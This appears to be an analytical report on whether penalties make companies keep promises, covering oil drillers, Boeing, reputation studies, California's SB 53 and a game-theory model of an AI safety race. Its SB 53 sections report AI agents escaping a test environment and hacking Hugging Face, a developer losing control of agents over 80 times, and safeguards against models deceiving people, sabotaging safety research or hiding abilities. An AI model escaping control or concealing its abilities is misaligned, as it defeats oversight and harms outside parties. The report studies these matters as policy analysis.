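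### When the company cannot pay

A penalty does not deter a company that would go bankrupt before paying it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose that a small oil driller owns assets worth $1 million, and that careless work gives it a 10% chance of causing $10 million of damage. Working carefully would cost $300,000 and remove the risk, so society would gain by avoiding $1 million of expected damage. But the driller can lose only what it owns, so carelessness costs it $100,000 on average, and it skips the precautions. Raising the fine from $10 million to $100 million would not change its decision.

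Now suppose the driller must buy insurance for the $9 million it could not pay itself. A fair premium is $900,000 if it is careless and nothing if it is careful. Carelessness then costs it $1 million in all, so spending $300,000 on precautions is worthwhile. This works only if the insurer can tell careful drillers from careless ones.

Texas introduced a requirement of this kind in 2001. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based premiums on a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to compare how small and large companies responded. Large companies already had enough assets to lose, so the law should have affected them less. Small companies should have changed the most if they had been relying on bankruptcy to protect them.

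Such penalties led small companies to produce less oil and gas, and their environmental outcomes improved substantially. Most of the production they gave up moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some expensive production stopped altogether, but Boomhower thinks this production may have done society more harm than good.

This is stronger evidence than the bond studies offer, because the state imposed the requirement and drillers could not choose it to suit existing plans. The comparison could still mislead if something else, such as a change in oil prices, affected small drillers differently at the same time. The law also worked partly by shifting production to other companies, which is good for the environment but different from persuading a careless company to take care.

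Even a deposit paid in advance fails if it is too small. Texas also collects bonds from oil companies before they begin to operate, based on how many wells they have. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that 31 companies worth more than $50 billion filed for bankruptcy in the state in one year during the pandemic, and that many wells were abandoned. Virginia Palacios, who runs the watchdog group Commission Shift, warned that taxpayers would have to pay to plug them. If a company deposits $500,000 for 200 wells that cost $40,000 each to plug, the deposit covers about 6% of the cost, and abandoning the wells saves the company $7.5 million.

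Environmental costs are hard to recover once a company is bankrupt. Kelli Norfleet, a bankruptcy lawyer, said in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026) that there is often little money left by the time the court considers them.

US federal law lets regulators accept a financially strong mining company's own promise to restore its land instead of requiring a deposit. This is called self-bonding. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy had all made such promises when they went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. DeSmog's *As Fracking Companies Face Bankruptcy, US Regulators Enable Firms to Duck Cleanup* (2019) describes how the coal industry used bankruptcy to try to escape its obligations to workers and the environment.

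A company's guarantee of its own debts loses its value just when someone needs to collect on it. A regulator who notices the company weakening can demand a proper deposit, but that may push the company into bankruptcy sooner. An insurer has a reason to raise its price as the risk grows, which gives the company a reason to respond while it still can.

### Boeing's broken agreement

Boeing could afford to pay, so its case tests whether a penalty works when the enforcer must decide whether to use it. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. On January 7, 2021, American prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to defraud the United States and signed a deferred prosecution agreement with it, under which they would delay the case and later drop it if Boeing kept certain promises. Boeing admitted the facts behind the charge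 and promised to build a programme to prevent and detect fraud.

On May 14, 2024, the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce that programme. This exposed Boeing to prosecution for any federal crime the department knew about, according to *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the department's official record of the case. Boeing had also agreed in advance that the department alone would decide whether a breach had occurred.

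In July 2024 prosecutors proposed that Boeing plead guilty, serve probation and accept an independent monitor. The judge rejected the deal in December, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor. In May 2025 the government and Boeing signed a new agreement not to prosecute the company. It required Boeing to pay $1.1 billion in fines and take remedial measures, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026). Boeing would choose its own compliance consultant in place of the monitor.

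The judge dismissed the case on November 6, 2025. He wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that the agreement failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. He called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", since Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession. But the law did not let him refuse a dismissal merely because he thought it unwise. The appeals court rejected the families' challenges in March 2026, and its decision took effect in June.

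The new agreement may also be hard to enforce. Relatives of the victims argued that the deadline for bringing charges had passed, so prosecutors could not revive the case if Boeing broke its word again. The judge mentioned this objection but did not rule on it.

The government settled with Boeing to avoid the uncertainty of a trial and to secure money for the victims' families, some of whom supported the agreement. But the original threat largely failed as a deterrent. Boeing had been told that it would face prosecution if it broke its promises, and when it broke them, it negotiated a different penalty. The case shows that such threats depend heavily on the enforcer's willingness to act, though one company's history can't show how often businesses reoffend after these agreements.

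### Does a bad reputation cost enough?

A company may keep its promises without any formal penalty if it expects to lose business by breaking them. Jonathan Karpoff, an American finance professor, and several co-authors have tried to measure this loss. They take the fall in a company's market value when news of its misconduct emerges and subtract the fines and other legal costs. The remainder is their estimate of the damage to its reputation, meaning the profits it will lose because customers, suppliers and investors will offer it worse terms.

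When companies published false accounts, lost reputation made up about two-thirds of their total loss in market value and was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties, according to *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*. Karpoff and his co-authors reached this estimate after also subtracting the part of the fall that only corrected a share price the false accounts had inflated.

The result for pollution was very different. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost market value when news of a violation broke, but only about as much as they would have to pay in legal penalties, so almost none of the loss came from damage to their reputation. According to a summary of the same title by the investment firm Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and measured the change in share price over two days.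 The researchers had records of fines for only 148 of these cases, so their estimate is less certain than the number of violations suggests.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the original analysis and then applied it to more recent violations. For these, they found smaller falls in share prices and, again, no significant loss of reputation on average. Wehrly worked on both studies, so the second was not entirely independent.

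The likely explanation is that the people harmed by pollution often do no business with the polluter. A deceived investor can sell the shares and a cheated customer can buy elsewhere, but someone living downstream of a factory may never have bought anything from it and so has no business to withdraw. In the condition for keeping a promise, R (the loss apart from the formal penalty) may therefore be close to zero when the harm falls on strangers.

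Companies' responses to public criticism seem to fit this explanation. In *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues classified by hand 21,932 press releases from the years before and after major violations such as oil spills. After being caught, companies did more to improve their reputations, but they concentrated on consumers whatever the violation, and their efforts usually did not benefit the people they had harmed. Companies that announced more environmental good works later reduced their environmental penalties by less. This does not prove that the publicity replaced real improvement, since companies with worse problems may also have had more to announce.

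Some investors expect reputation to work better for sustainability-linked bonds. Michaël Soued of Ostrum Asset Management told Sustainable Investor that a company that misses a target will have to pay more when it next borrows, and that this matters more to large companies than the penalty. This is plausible because lenders, unlike a factory's neighbours, can charge a company more interest after it breaks a promise. But Enel's experience suggests that lenders may forgive a company that gives a good explanation for missing its target, which companies can usually do.

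### What separates the stronger penalties from the weaker ones

| Penalty | Is money secured in advance? | Who enforces it? | How clear is the trigger? | Is it large enough? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas insurance requirement | Yes, through an insurer | State and insurer | Fairly clear | Large for small drillers | Less pollution; production moved to safer companies |
| Coal companies' own guarantees | No | State regulator | Fairly clear | Large on paper only | Guarantees lost value in bankruptcy |
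| Sustainability-linked bonds | No | Bondholders, under a contract | Usually a number | Usually too small | Enel and others paid; effect on total emissions unclear |
| Boeing's 2021 agreement | No | Federal prosecutors | A matter of judgement | Potentially large | Breach followed by a new settlement |
| Loss of reputation after pollution | No | Customers and investors | None | Close to zero | Little punishment beyond legal penalties |

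Only the Texas law combined all four features, and it also has the best evidence of changing behaviour. A single success can't show how much each feature contributed. The failures are more informative because each lacked something the Texas law had.

Money secured in advance matters most when the company may not survive. Enel had deposited nothing, but its bondholders got their money because it could easily pay and its contract left little to dispute. A coal company's promise to pay was worth much less because the company was likely to be bankrupt when payment was due. A young company that spends heavily and depends on new investment is more like the coal company, even if investors currently value it at billions.

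For a company that can pay, the size of the penalty and the independence of the enforcer matter more than a deposit. Enel's bonds had a clear trigger and reliable enforcement, but the penalty was too small to affect a decision about closing coal plants. Boeing faced a much more serious threat, but the prosecutors who had to carry it out preferred to settle. A deposit would not have solved that problem if the same prosecutors had been free to return it. They would have needed to hand the decision to someone with no power to negotiate, and to define a breach more precisely than a failure to run a good compliance programme.

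## Can the law turn a company's own promise into a duty?

A legislature can penalize a company for breaking its own promise, even if the company would never have agreed to such a penalty in a contract. California did this with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. Large AI developers must write, publish and follow their own safety rules. The state can fine a developer that breaks its rules or makes false statements about them.

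This spares legislators from deciding which tests and safeguards an AI company should use. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in methods that do not work, while waiting for better evidence leaves the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets the companies, which have much of the technical knowledge, choose their own methods, and requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check.

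SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on checking what they do. Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, objected that the law has no way to verify that companies keep their commitments and sets no standard for what those commitments must contain.

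### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, according to AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company that has trained such a model, or begun to, is a "frontier developer". It is a "large" one if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

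Only large developers have to publish a safety framework. A start-up with $300 million in revenue must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but it has no duty to adopt its own rules. A company that built an equally dangerous model with less computation could fall outside the law altogether. A state department must therefore recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

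The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the capabilities it treats as dangerous, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The law sets no minimum for any of them. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with the law. In it, the company writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". OpenAI can't breach that sentence, because the wording doesn't commit it to consulting anyone.

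Other sentences in the same document do create duties. OpenAI writes that if the remaining risk from a model exceeds acceptable levels, it will not deploy the model without further safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation is right that SB 53 itself does not oblige a company to reduce a danger it has found, but a company's own framework can. OpenAI would now break state law if it released a model it had judged too risky. However, OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable, so the state would probably need internal records to prove a breach.

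By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, and whether the company is following its framework. It excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

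Only the Attorney General can sue for the fines, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million each. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill. The law provides only for fines in these cases and gives nobody the power to block a release.

Someone also has to find out when a company breaks its rules. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General, to federal authorities or to a colleague with power to act on it. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share the reports it receives with their directors every quarter. In the condition for keeping a promise, these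 rules raise p, the chance that a company ends up paying.

### Changing the rule first

The main weakness of SB 53 is that a company can change a rule in its own framework before acting against it. A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It needs no one's permission, and the law sets no standard for the justification.

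Suppose a company has promised that an outside evaluator will test every model for four weeks before release. A rival then launches a similar model, and the company wants to release its own on Friday. If it skips the test without changing its rule, it risks a fine of up to $1 million. If it deletes the rule on Thursday, it must publicly explain the change within 30 days, and "a competitor has released a similar model" would probably be enough if that were the real reason. (The statute does not specify whether a company can rely on a new rule before publishing it, so a cautious company would publish at once.) The fine therefore mainly penalises companies that are careless or that want credit for a rule they no longer follow.

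OpenAI's procedure for amending its framework imposes few obstacles. Its lawyers oversee the process and present material changes to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", but the document does not give the committee a veto.

A company can also keep its more demanding promises out of the legal document. Anthropic did this before the law took effect. It wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as "our voluntary safety policy", which could go further than the law. Anthropic withdrew the pause commitment, which was in the voluntary policy, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Under Anthropic's division of the documents, the law did not require it to justify the withdrawal, though it did give a justification.

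OpenAI made a similar division in May. It designed the Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and kept its older Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

This suggests that the law discourages companies from putting ambitious promises where the state can enforce them. The evidence that it leads them to promise less overall is weaker. Anthropic's stated reasons for dropping the pause commitment concerned competitors and uncertain science, not SB 53. Company frameworks were also weak before the law took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives a median score of 20% for how companies govern risk and 16% for how they identify it, and reports that some commitments appeared to have weakened without clear justification.

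The law does make it harder to weaken a promise in secret. A company must now publish and explain any material change to its binding framework, and it can't claim to follow rules it has dropped. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, argued that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly". The ban on false statements also covers anything a company says outside the binding framework about how it manages catastrophic risk. The state could fine Anthropic for claiming to follow a rule in its voluntary policy while ignoring it, but Anthropic could still lawfully drop the rule if it did so openly.

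A legislature could make it harder for a company to weaken its own rules by requiring a wait, perhaps of 90 days, before a weaker rule takes effect, and by applying the old rule to any model already in training. The company could still change its rules, but not quickly in response to a single launch by a rival. It would also have to keep following a mistaken rule during the wait, unless a regulator could approve an earlier change.

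### Two allegations and a lawsuit

The first public allegation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, claimed OpenAI had not applied the safeguards its own framework required for such models, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The safeguards are meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

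OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring these safeguards only for a model that both posed high cyber risk and could work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it had published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this kind of independence and relied on indirect ones.

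Even if OpenAI interpreted its own rule correctly, it decided what the rule meant when it already had a model to release. Reinterpreting a rule is easier than amending it. A court could reject OpenAI's interpretation only if the Attorney General brought a case, and his office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

In September the Midas Project made a second accusation, in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, which Forlini (2026) describes. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. It defines three risk tiers for each danger except manipulation, for which OpenAI is still developing an approach. Since publishing the framework, OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6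 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI again replied that it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyber risk.

The Frontier Governance Framework gives OpenAI a partial defence, because it commits the company to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and describes the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself. But the framework also says, without any such qualification, that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. SB 53 appears to have required OpenAI to publish a summary of any such estimate for the three models, and if OpenAI made none, it apparently failed to follow its own framework. OpenAI can't easily point to its other tests, because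 according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. The maximum fine would be $3 million if the state treated each release as one violation, and $9 million if it counted each of the three missing tiers separately for every release.

California did sue OpenAI on November 16, 2026, but over a separate incident. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

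The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested such agents under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, and states that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that Bonta's office had insisted on keeping in control of the company a year earlier.

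OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The company pointed to the detailed reports it had published since the attack and to stronger safeguards.

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. The law's definitions may explain why the attack wasn't covered. A loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could kill or seriously injure more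 than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, while SB 53 would allow only fines. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but asked California to strengthen it a month after the attack, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

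### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as inspired by SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Any such law shares California's weakness if it lets companies rewrite their rules and requires only notice.

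The European Union's AI Act instead directly requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how a company can show that it is doing so. Companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but the Act's duties still apply to them.

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of the safety framework it wrote under the code. In it, OpenAI promises to consider every six months whether its risk report on its most capable models needs updating, and to draw up a plan to correct any failure to follow the code.

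In Europe, a company gains less by deleting one of its own rules, because it still has a legal duty to reduce the risk that the rule addressed. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce this duty with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with €20 billion in revenue would be €600 million. But the Commission would have to show that the company had done too little about a risk, which is harder than showing that it skipped a test it had promised to run.

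### False statements to customers and investors

Consumer law penalises misleading claims whether or not a statute mentions AI. On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally for deceptive trade practices, misrepresentation and negligence, among other claims. It seeks up to $10,000 per violation and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida's Attorney General accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving users about ChatGPT's dangers (Fischer, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). By November, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT.

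Consumer laws work best against claims about the present. A claim such as "We monitor every test" is true or false on the day a company publishes it, but "We will pause if our safeguards fall behind" is a promise about the future, and it deceives people only if the company doesn't mean it when making it. To win, a state would need something like an email showing that executives had already decided to ignore the promise. The law can therefore stop a company from advertising a commitment it no longer keeps, but it can't force a company that has sincerely changed its mind to keep the commitment.

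Investors who sue over a broken promise have the same difficulty, and American securities law also protects companies' statements about the future if they carry suitable warnings. This protection covers only companies that already file public reports, and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. It therefore does not cover forecasts and plans in the documents for Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, although a court may still decide that prominent warnings kept those statements from misleading anyone.

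Anthropic warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, similar statements in its regular reports can qualify for the protection.

Even a successful securities suit compensates investors for their losses, not the people an unsafe model has harmed. If a company's share price rose when it dropped a safety promise, its shareholders would usually have no loss to claim.

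### Liability for harm

A withdrawn promise can still matter in a negligence case. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts often judge whether a company took reasonable care by looking at what similar companies do and what experts recommend. Suppose most leading developers test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. A company that dropped this test from its policy and was then sued over an attack would have trouble arguing that the test was unnecessary.

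Company promises can also weaken a legal duty. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made their safety rules depend partly on what rivals did, they made it easier for all three to lower their safeguards together. Courts could then treat the lower standard as normal. A court can find a whole industry careless, but it is easier to prove that one company did less than the rest.

Negligence law also requires a victim who can show that the company's carelessness caused the harm. The attack on Hugging Face has already led to a private class action against OpenAI. Duball reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's computer fraud law and cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't use its AI's autonomy as a defence. They can't sue OpenAI for breaking its own framework, because SB 53 reserves those cases for the Attorney General. Like an uninsured oil driller, an AI company might be unable to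 pay the damages after a catastrophe.

### Letting shareholders sue

Dhruv Aggarwal, a law professor at Northwestern University, proposes having shareholders enforce a company's promises. In *Self-Binding Corporations*, his summary of the proposal on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he notes that the charters of Boeing and Google are only seven and eleven pages long and let each company engage in any lawful business. Boeing's contains no policy relevant to its aircraft accidents, and Google's contains none on data privacy. If Google put specific privacy rules in its charter or by-laws, its shareholders could sue when it broke them.

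Directors of Delaware companies already have a duty to oversee compliance with the law, but that duty requires nothing beyond existing law. A rule in a company's charter could require more, and Aggarwal argues that Delaware law already permits one. Such a rule would work best if it were specific. Armour and colleagues describe how directors can miss a distant climate target through a series of decisions that each look reasonable. A rule against releasing any model before publishing an outside evaluator's report leaves much less room for this kind of gradual failure.

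One objection is that more rules would bring more frivolous lawsuits. Aggarwal replies that each company could choose only the rules worth the risk, and that Delaware's judges would dismiss weak cases quickly.

It is harder to see why managers would expose themselves to lawsuits at all. Aggarwal expects large institutional investors to press them to do so, since they own stakes in most major companies and already campaign on governance. These investors might well support a privacy rule that saves a company from expensive judgments. But they have much less reason to support a rule that could delay a profitable AI model, and even if they did, they could later vote with the board to remove it.

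The proposal might be more useful at Anthropic, where the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, but if the founders put a safety rule in the charter, someone with a few shares could ask a court to enforce it. The founders would still have to agree to the rule, and they would have a large say in whether to repeal it.

### Morally binding

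At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after their chief executives met President Trump. As Duball describes its four points, the companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority to prevent the models from hacking into other systems, undergo outside evaluation, and have an independent board committee review reports on their internal controls.

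Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by companies. A company that broke the commitment would owe nothing under it. It might be embarrassed and add to the pressure for legislation, but only if somebody noticed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement a start.

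State law could indirectly make the commitment partly enforceable. If a company copied the commitment's terms into a framework under SB 53, California could fine it for breaking them. If the company falsely told customers that an outside auditor had examined its models, a state could sue it for deception.

Both possibilities depend on the states keeping their power over AI companies. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Some members of Congress have tried to block state AI laws, and 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress in November 2025 to oppose a moratorium on them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. By May 2026 xAI and the US Justice Department were challenging Colorado's AI law in court, as Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial,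 Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) notes. Duball describes Congress as deadlocked on a federal law, which Trump opposes.

Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model, a power that nobody has under SB 53, and that no other agency could suspend one. The department would have to prove a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

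The draft would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, all central to SB 53. AI companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and the evaluators would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Anthropic conceded that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

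A power to block models would be valuable in an emergency but is poorly suited to enforcing promises. A company that skips a test it promised to run has broken its word whether or not the model is dangerous. But the Commerce Department could act only after proving that a disaster was imminent, and the skipped test might have provided the best proof.

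## How large a penalty would hold AI companies that are racing?

An AI company that breaks a safety promise may gain early sales and may also beat its rivals to a market that the first arrival will dominate. A penalty has to outweigh both gains. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) used game theory to work out when developers in such a race would promise to be careful and keep their word. Their results support punishing broken promises rather than punishing everyone who takes risks, but they assume a sanction much harsher than any fine in today's AI laws.

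### A race between two developers

Two developers compete to finish an AI system that will dominate its market. Each of them either takes safety precautions in every round of work or never takes any. Precautions cost money and slow the work down.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main results |
|---|---|---|
| W | Average number of rounds a careful developer needs to finish | 100 |
| B | Prize for finishing first, which developers split if they tie | 10,000 |
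| b | Market income that the two developers share in each round | 4 |
| c | Cost of precautions in each round | 1 |
| s | Speed of a careless developer (a careful one has speed 1) | 1.5 |
| pᵣ | Chance that carelessness causes a disaster that wipes out the careless developer's gains | Varies |

The developers divide the market income in proportion to their speed. Against a careless rival, a careful developer gets 1.6 of the 4 units and keeps 0.6 after paying for precautions. It also loses the race. Each developer's average payoff per round is:

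| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | B/2W + b/2 − c | b/(s+1) − c |
| Careless developer | (1 − pᵣ) × (sB/W + sb/(s+1)) | (1 − pᵣ) × (sB/2W + b/2) |

A careful developer therefore earns 51 against a careful rival and 0.6 against a careless one, whatever the risk of disaster. A careless developer's payoff depends heavily on that risk:

| Chance of disaster | Careless, against a careful rival | Careless, against a careless rival |
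|---|---|---|
| 10% | 137.2 | 69.3 |
| 60% | 61.0 | 30.8 |
| 90% | 15.2 | 7.7 |

At a 60% risk, each developer does better by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does. Skipping them earns it 61 rather than 51 if the rival is careful, and 30.8 rather than 0.6 if the rival is careless. Both therefore end up with 30.8, when they could have had 51 by both being careful. At a 10% risk, two careless developers earn more than two careful ones, so Han and colleagues count carelessness as the better outcome. At a 90% risk, a developer with a careful rival does best to be careful too.

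Because the prize is so large, b and c hardly affect the thresholds. Two careful developers do better than two careless ones if pᵣ is above 1 − 1/s, or about 33%. But without rules, developers tend to settle on safety only if pᵣ is above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they need some outside reason to be careful.

### Adding a promise and a sanction

Han and colleagues do not assume that developers calculate their best strategy. They imagine a population of 100 developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing well. Developer A copies developer B with probability

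1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))),

where f_A and f_B are their average payoffs and β measures how strongly success attracts imitators. If β is 1, a developer has a 73% chance of copying one that earns a single unit more. Now and then a developer tries a strategy at random. Han and colleagues assume that these experiments are rare enough for one strategy to take over before the next experiment begins, and they calculate how much of the time each strategy prevails in the long run.

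Before a race starts, the two developers can promise each other to be careful. The promise binds them only if both agree, and it may carry a small cost. Some developers never promise, and are either always careful or always careless. Others promise and then cheat. The rest offer to promise, and are careful if their rival also promises but skip precautions if it refuses. Some of this last group also punish rivals who break their promises.

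The punishment is a loss of speed. In one version, the honest developer slows from 1 to 0.7 to punish the cheat, which slows from 1.5 to 0.5, so the honest developer still wins. If punishing the cheat brings the honest developer to a stop, the cheat wins. An outside institution can impose the sanction instead, and then the honest developer loses no speed.

Compared with having no rules, promises backed by penalties help most at intermediate risks. At a 60% risk, two developers who keep their promises earn 51 each, minus the cost of promising. A developer that refuses to promise earns only 30.8 against them, because they also skip precautions when they meet it, so it can no longer exploit them. Promises help less at low risks, where developers who openly refuse to promise take over and nobody punishes them, and at high risks, where most developers are careful without promising anything.

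Blanket punishment of all careless developers did worse in two situations. When punishment was effective and put little burden on the punisher, it suppressed risk-taking even where the risk was low and both developers would have gained from speed. When it put a heavy burden on the punisher, many developers remained careless at intermediate risks. Promises reduced carelessness further at those risks, though some developers still broke them. The results were similar when an institution punished developers. A lighter institutional sanction suppressed less of the harmless risk-taking, but also less of the dangerous kind.

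Han and colleagues count only the developers' own gains and losses, a serious omission for AI. Including harm to outsiders changes the result when the risk of disaster is low. With a 10% chance of disaster and the values above, it is better for both developers to be careful if a disaster would do outsiders harm worth more than about 2.4 times the prize. Letting reckless developers opt out is then no longer an advantage of voluntary promises.

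The two developers are also equally capable, always detect cheating, and cannot amend a promise halfway through the race, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both kept the power to amend theirs. Han and colleagues suggest enforcing the promises through legal contracts, but two rivals that had promised each other restraint could agree to cancel the contract and race. The researchers also did not test any of this on real companies. Their work is useful mainly for explaining why a promise should depend on rivals' promises and why the sanction should take away the chance of winning.

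### What is an early release worth?

Existing AI laws punish offenders with fines rather than by slowing them down, so the fine has to match the value of a lead in the race. Anthropic is a convenient example because it has published its accounts. Its revenue rose from $11,555 million in the second quarter of 2026 to $16,956 million in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

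Imagine that Anthropic has promised an outside safety test lasting three months and could release its next model at once by skipping it. A rough estimate of the gain is

G = quarterly revenue × extra sales from the new model × share of those sales kept as profit.

Only the first of these figures is known. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable charges, was 15%. Extra sales could earn a higher margin than this average, because the company must pay for much of its computing power whether it uses it or not. They could also earn a lower one if the company had to rent more computers at short notice, which raised its costs in the third quarter.

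The size of the extra sales is even less certain. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. That suggests a better model can quickly bring in a lot of money. The first three rows below assume that a better model raises sales by 10%, 25% or 50% and that Anthropic keeps 15%, 40% or 60% of the increase.

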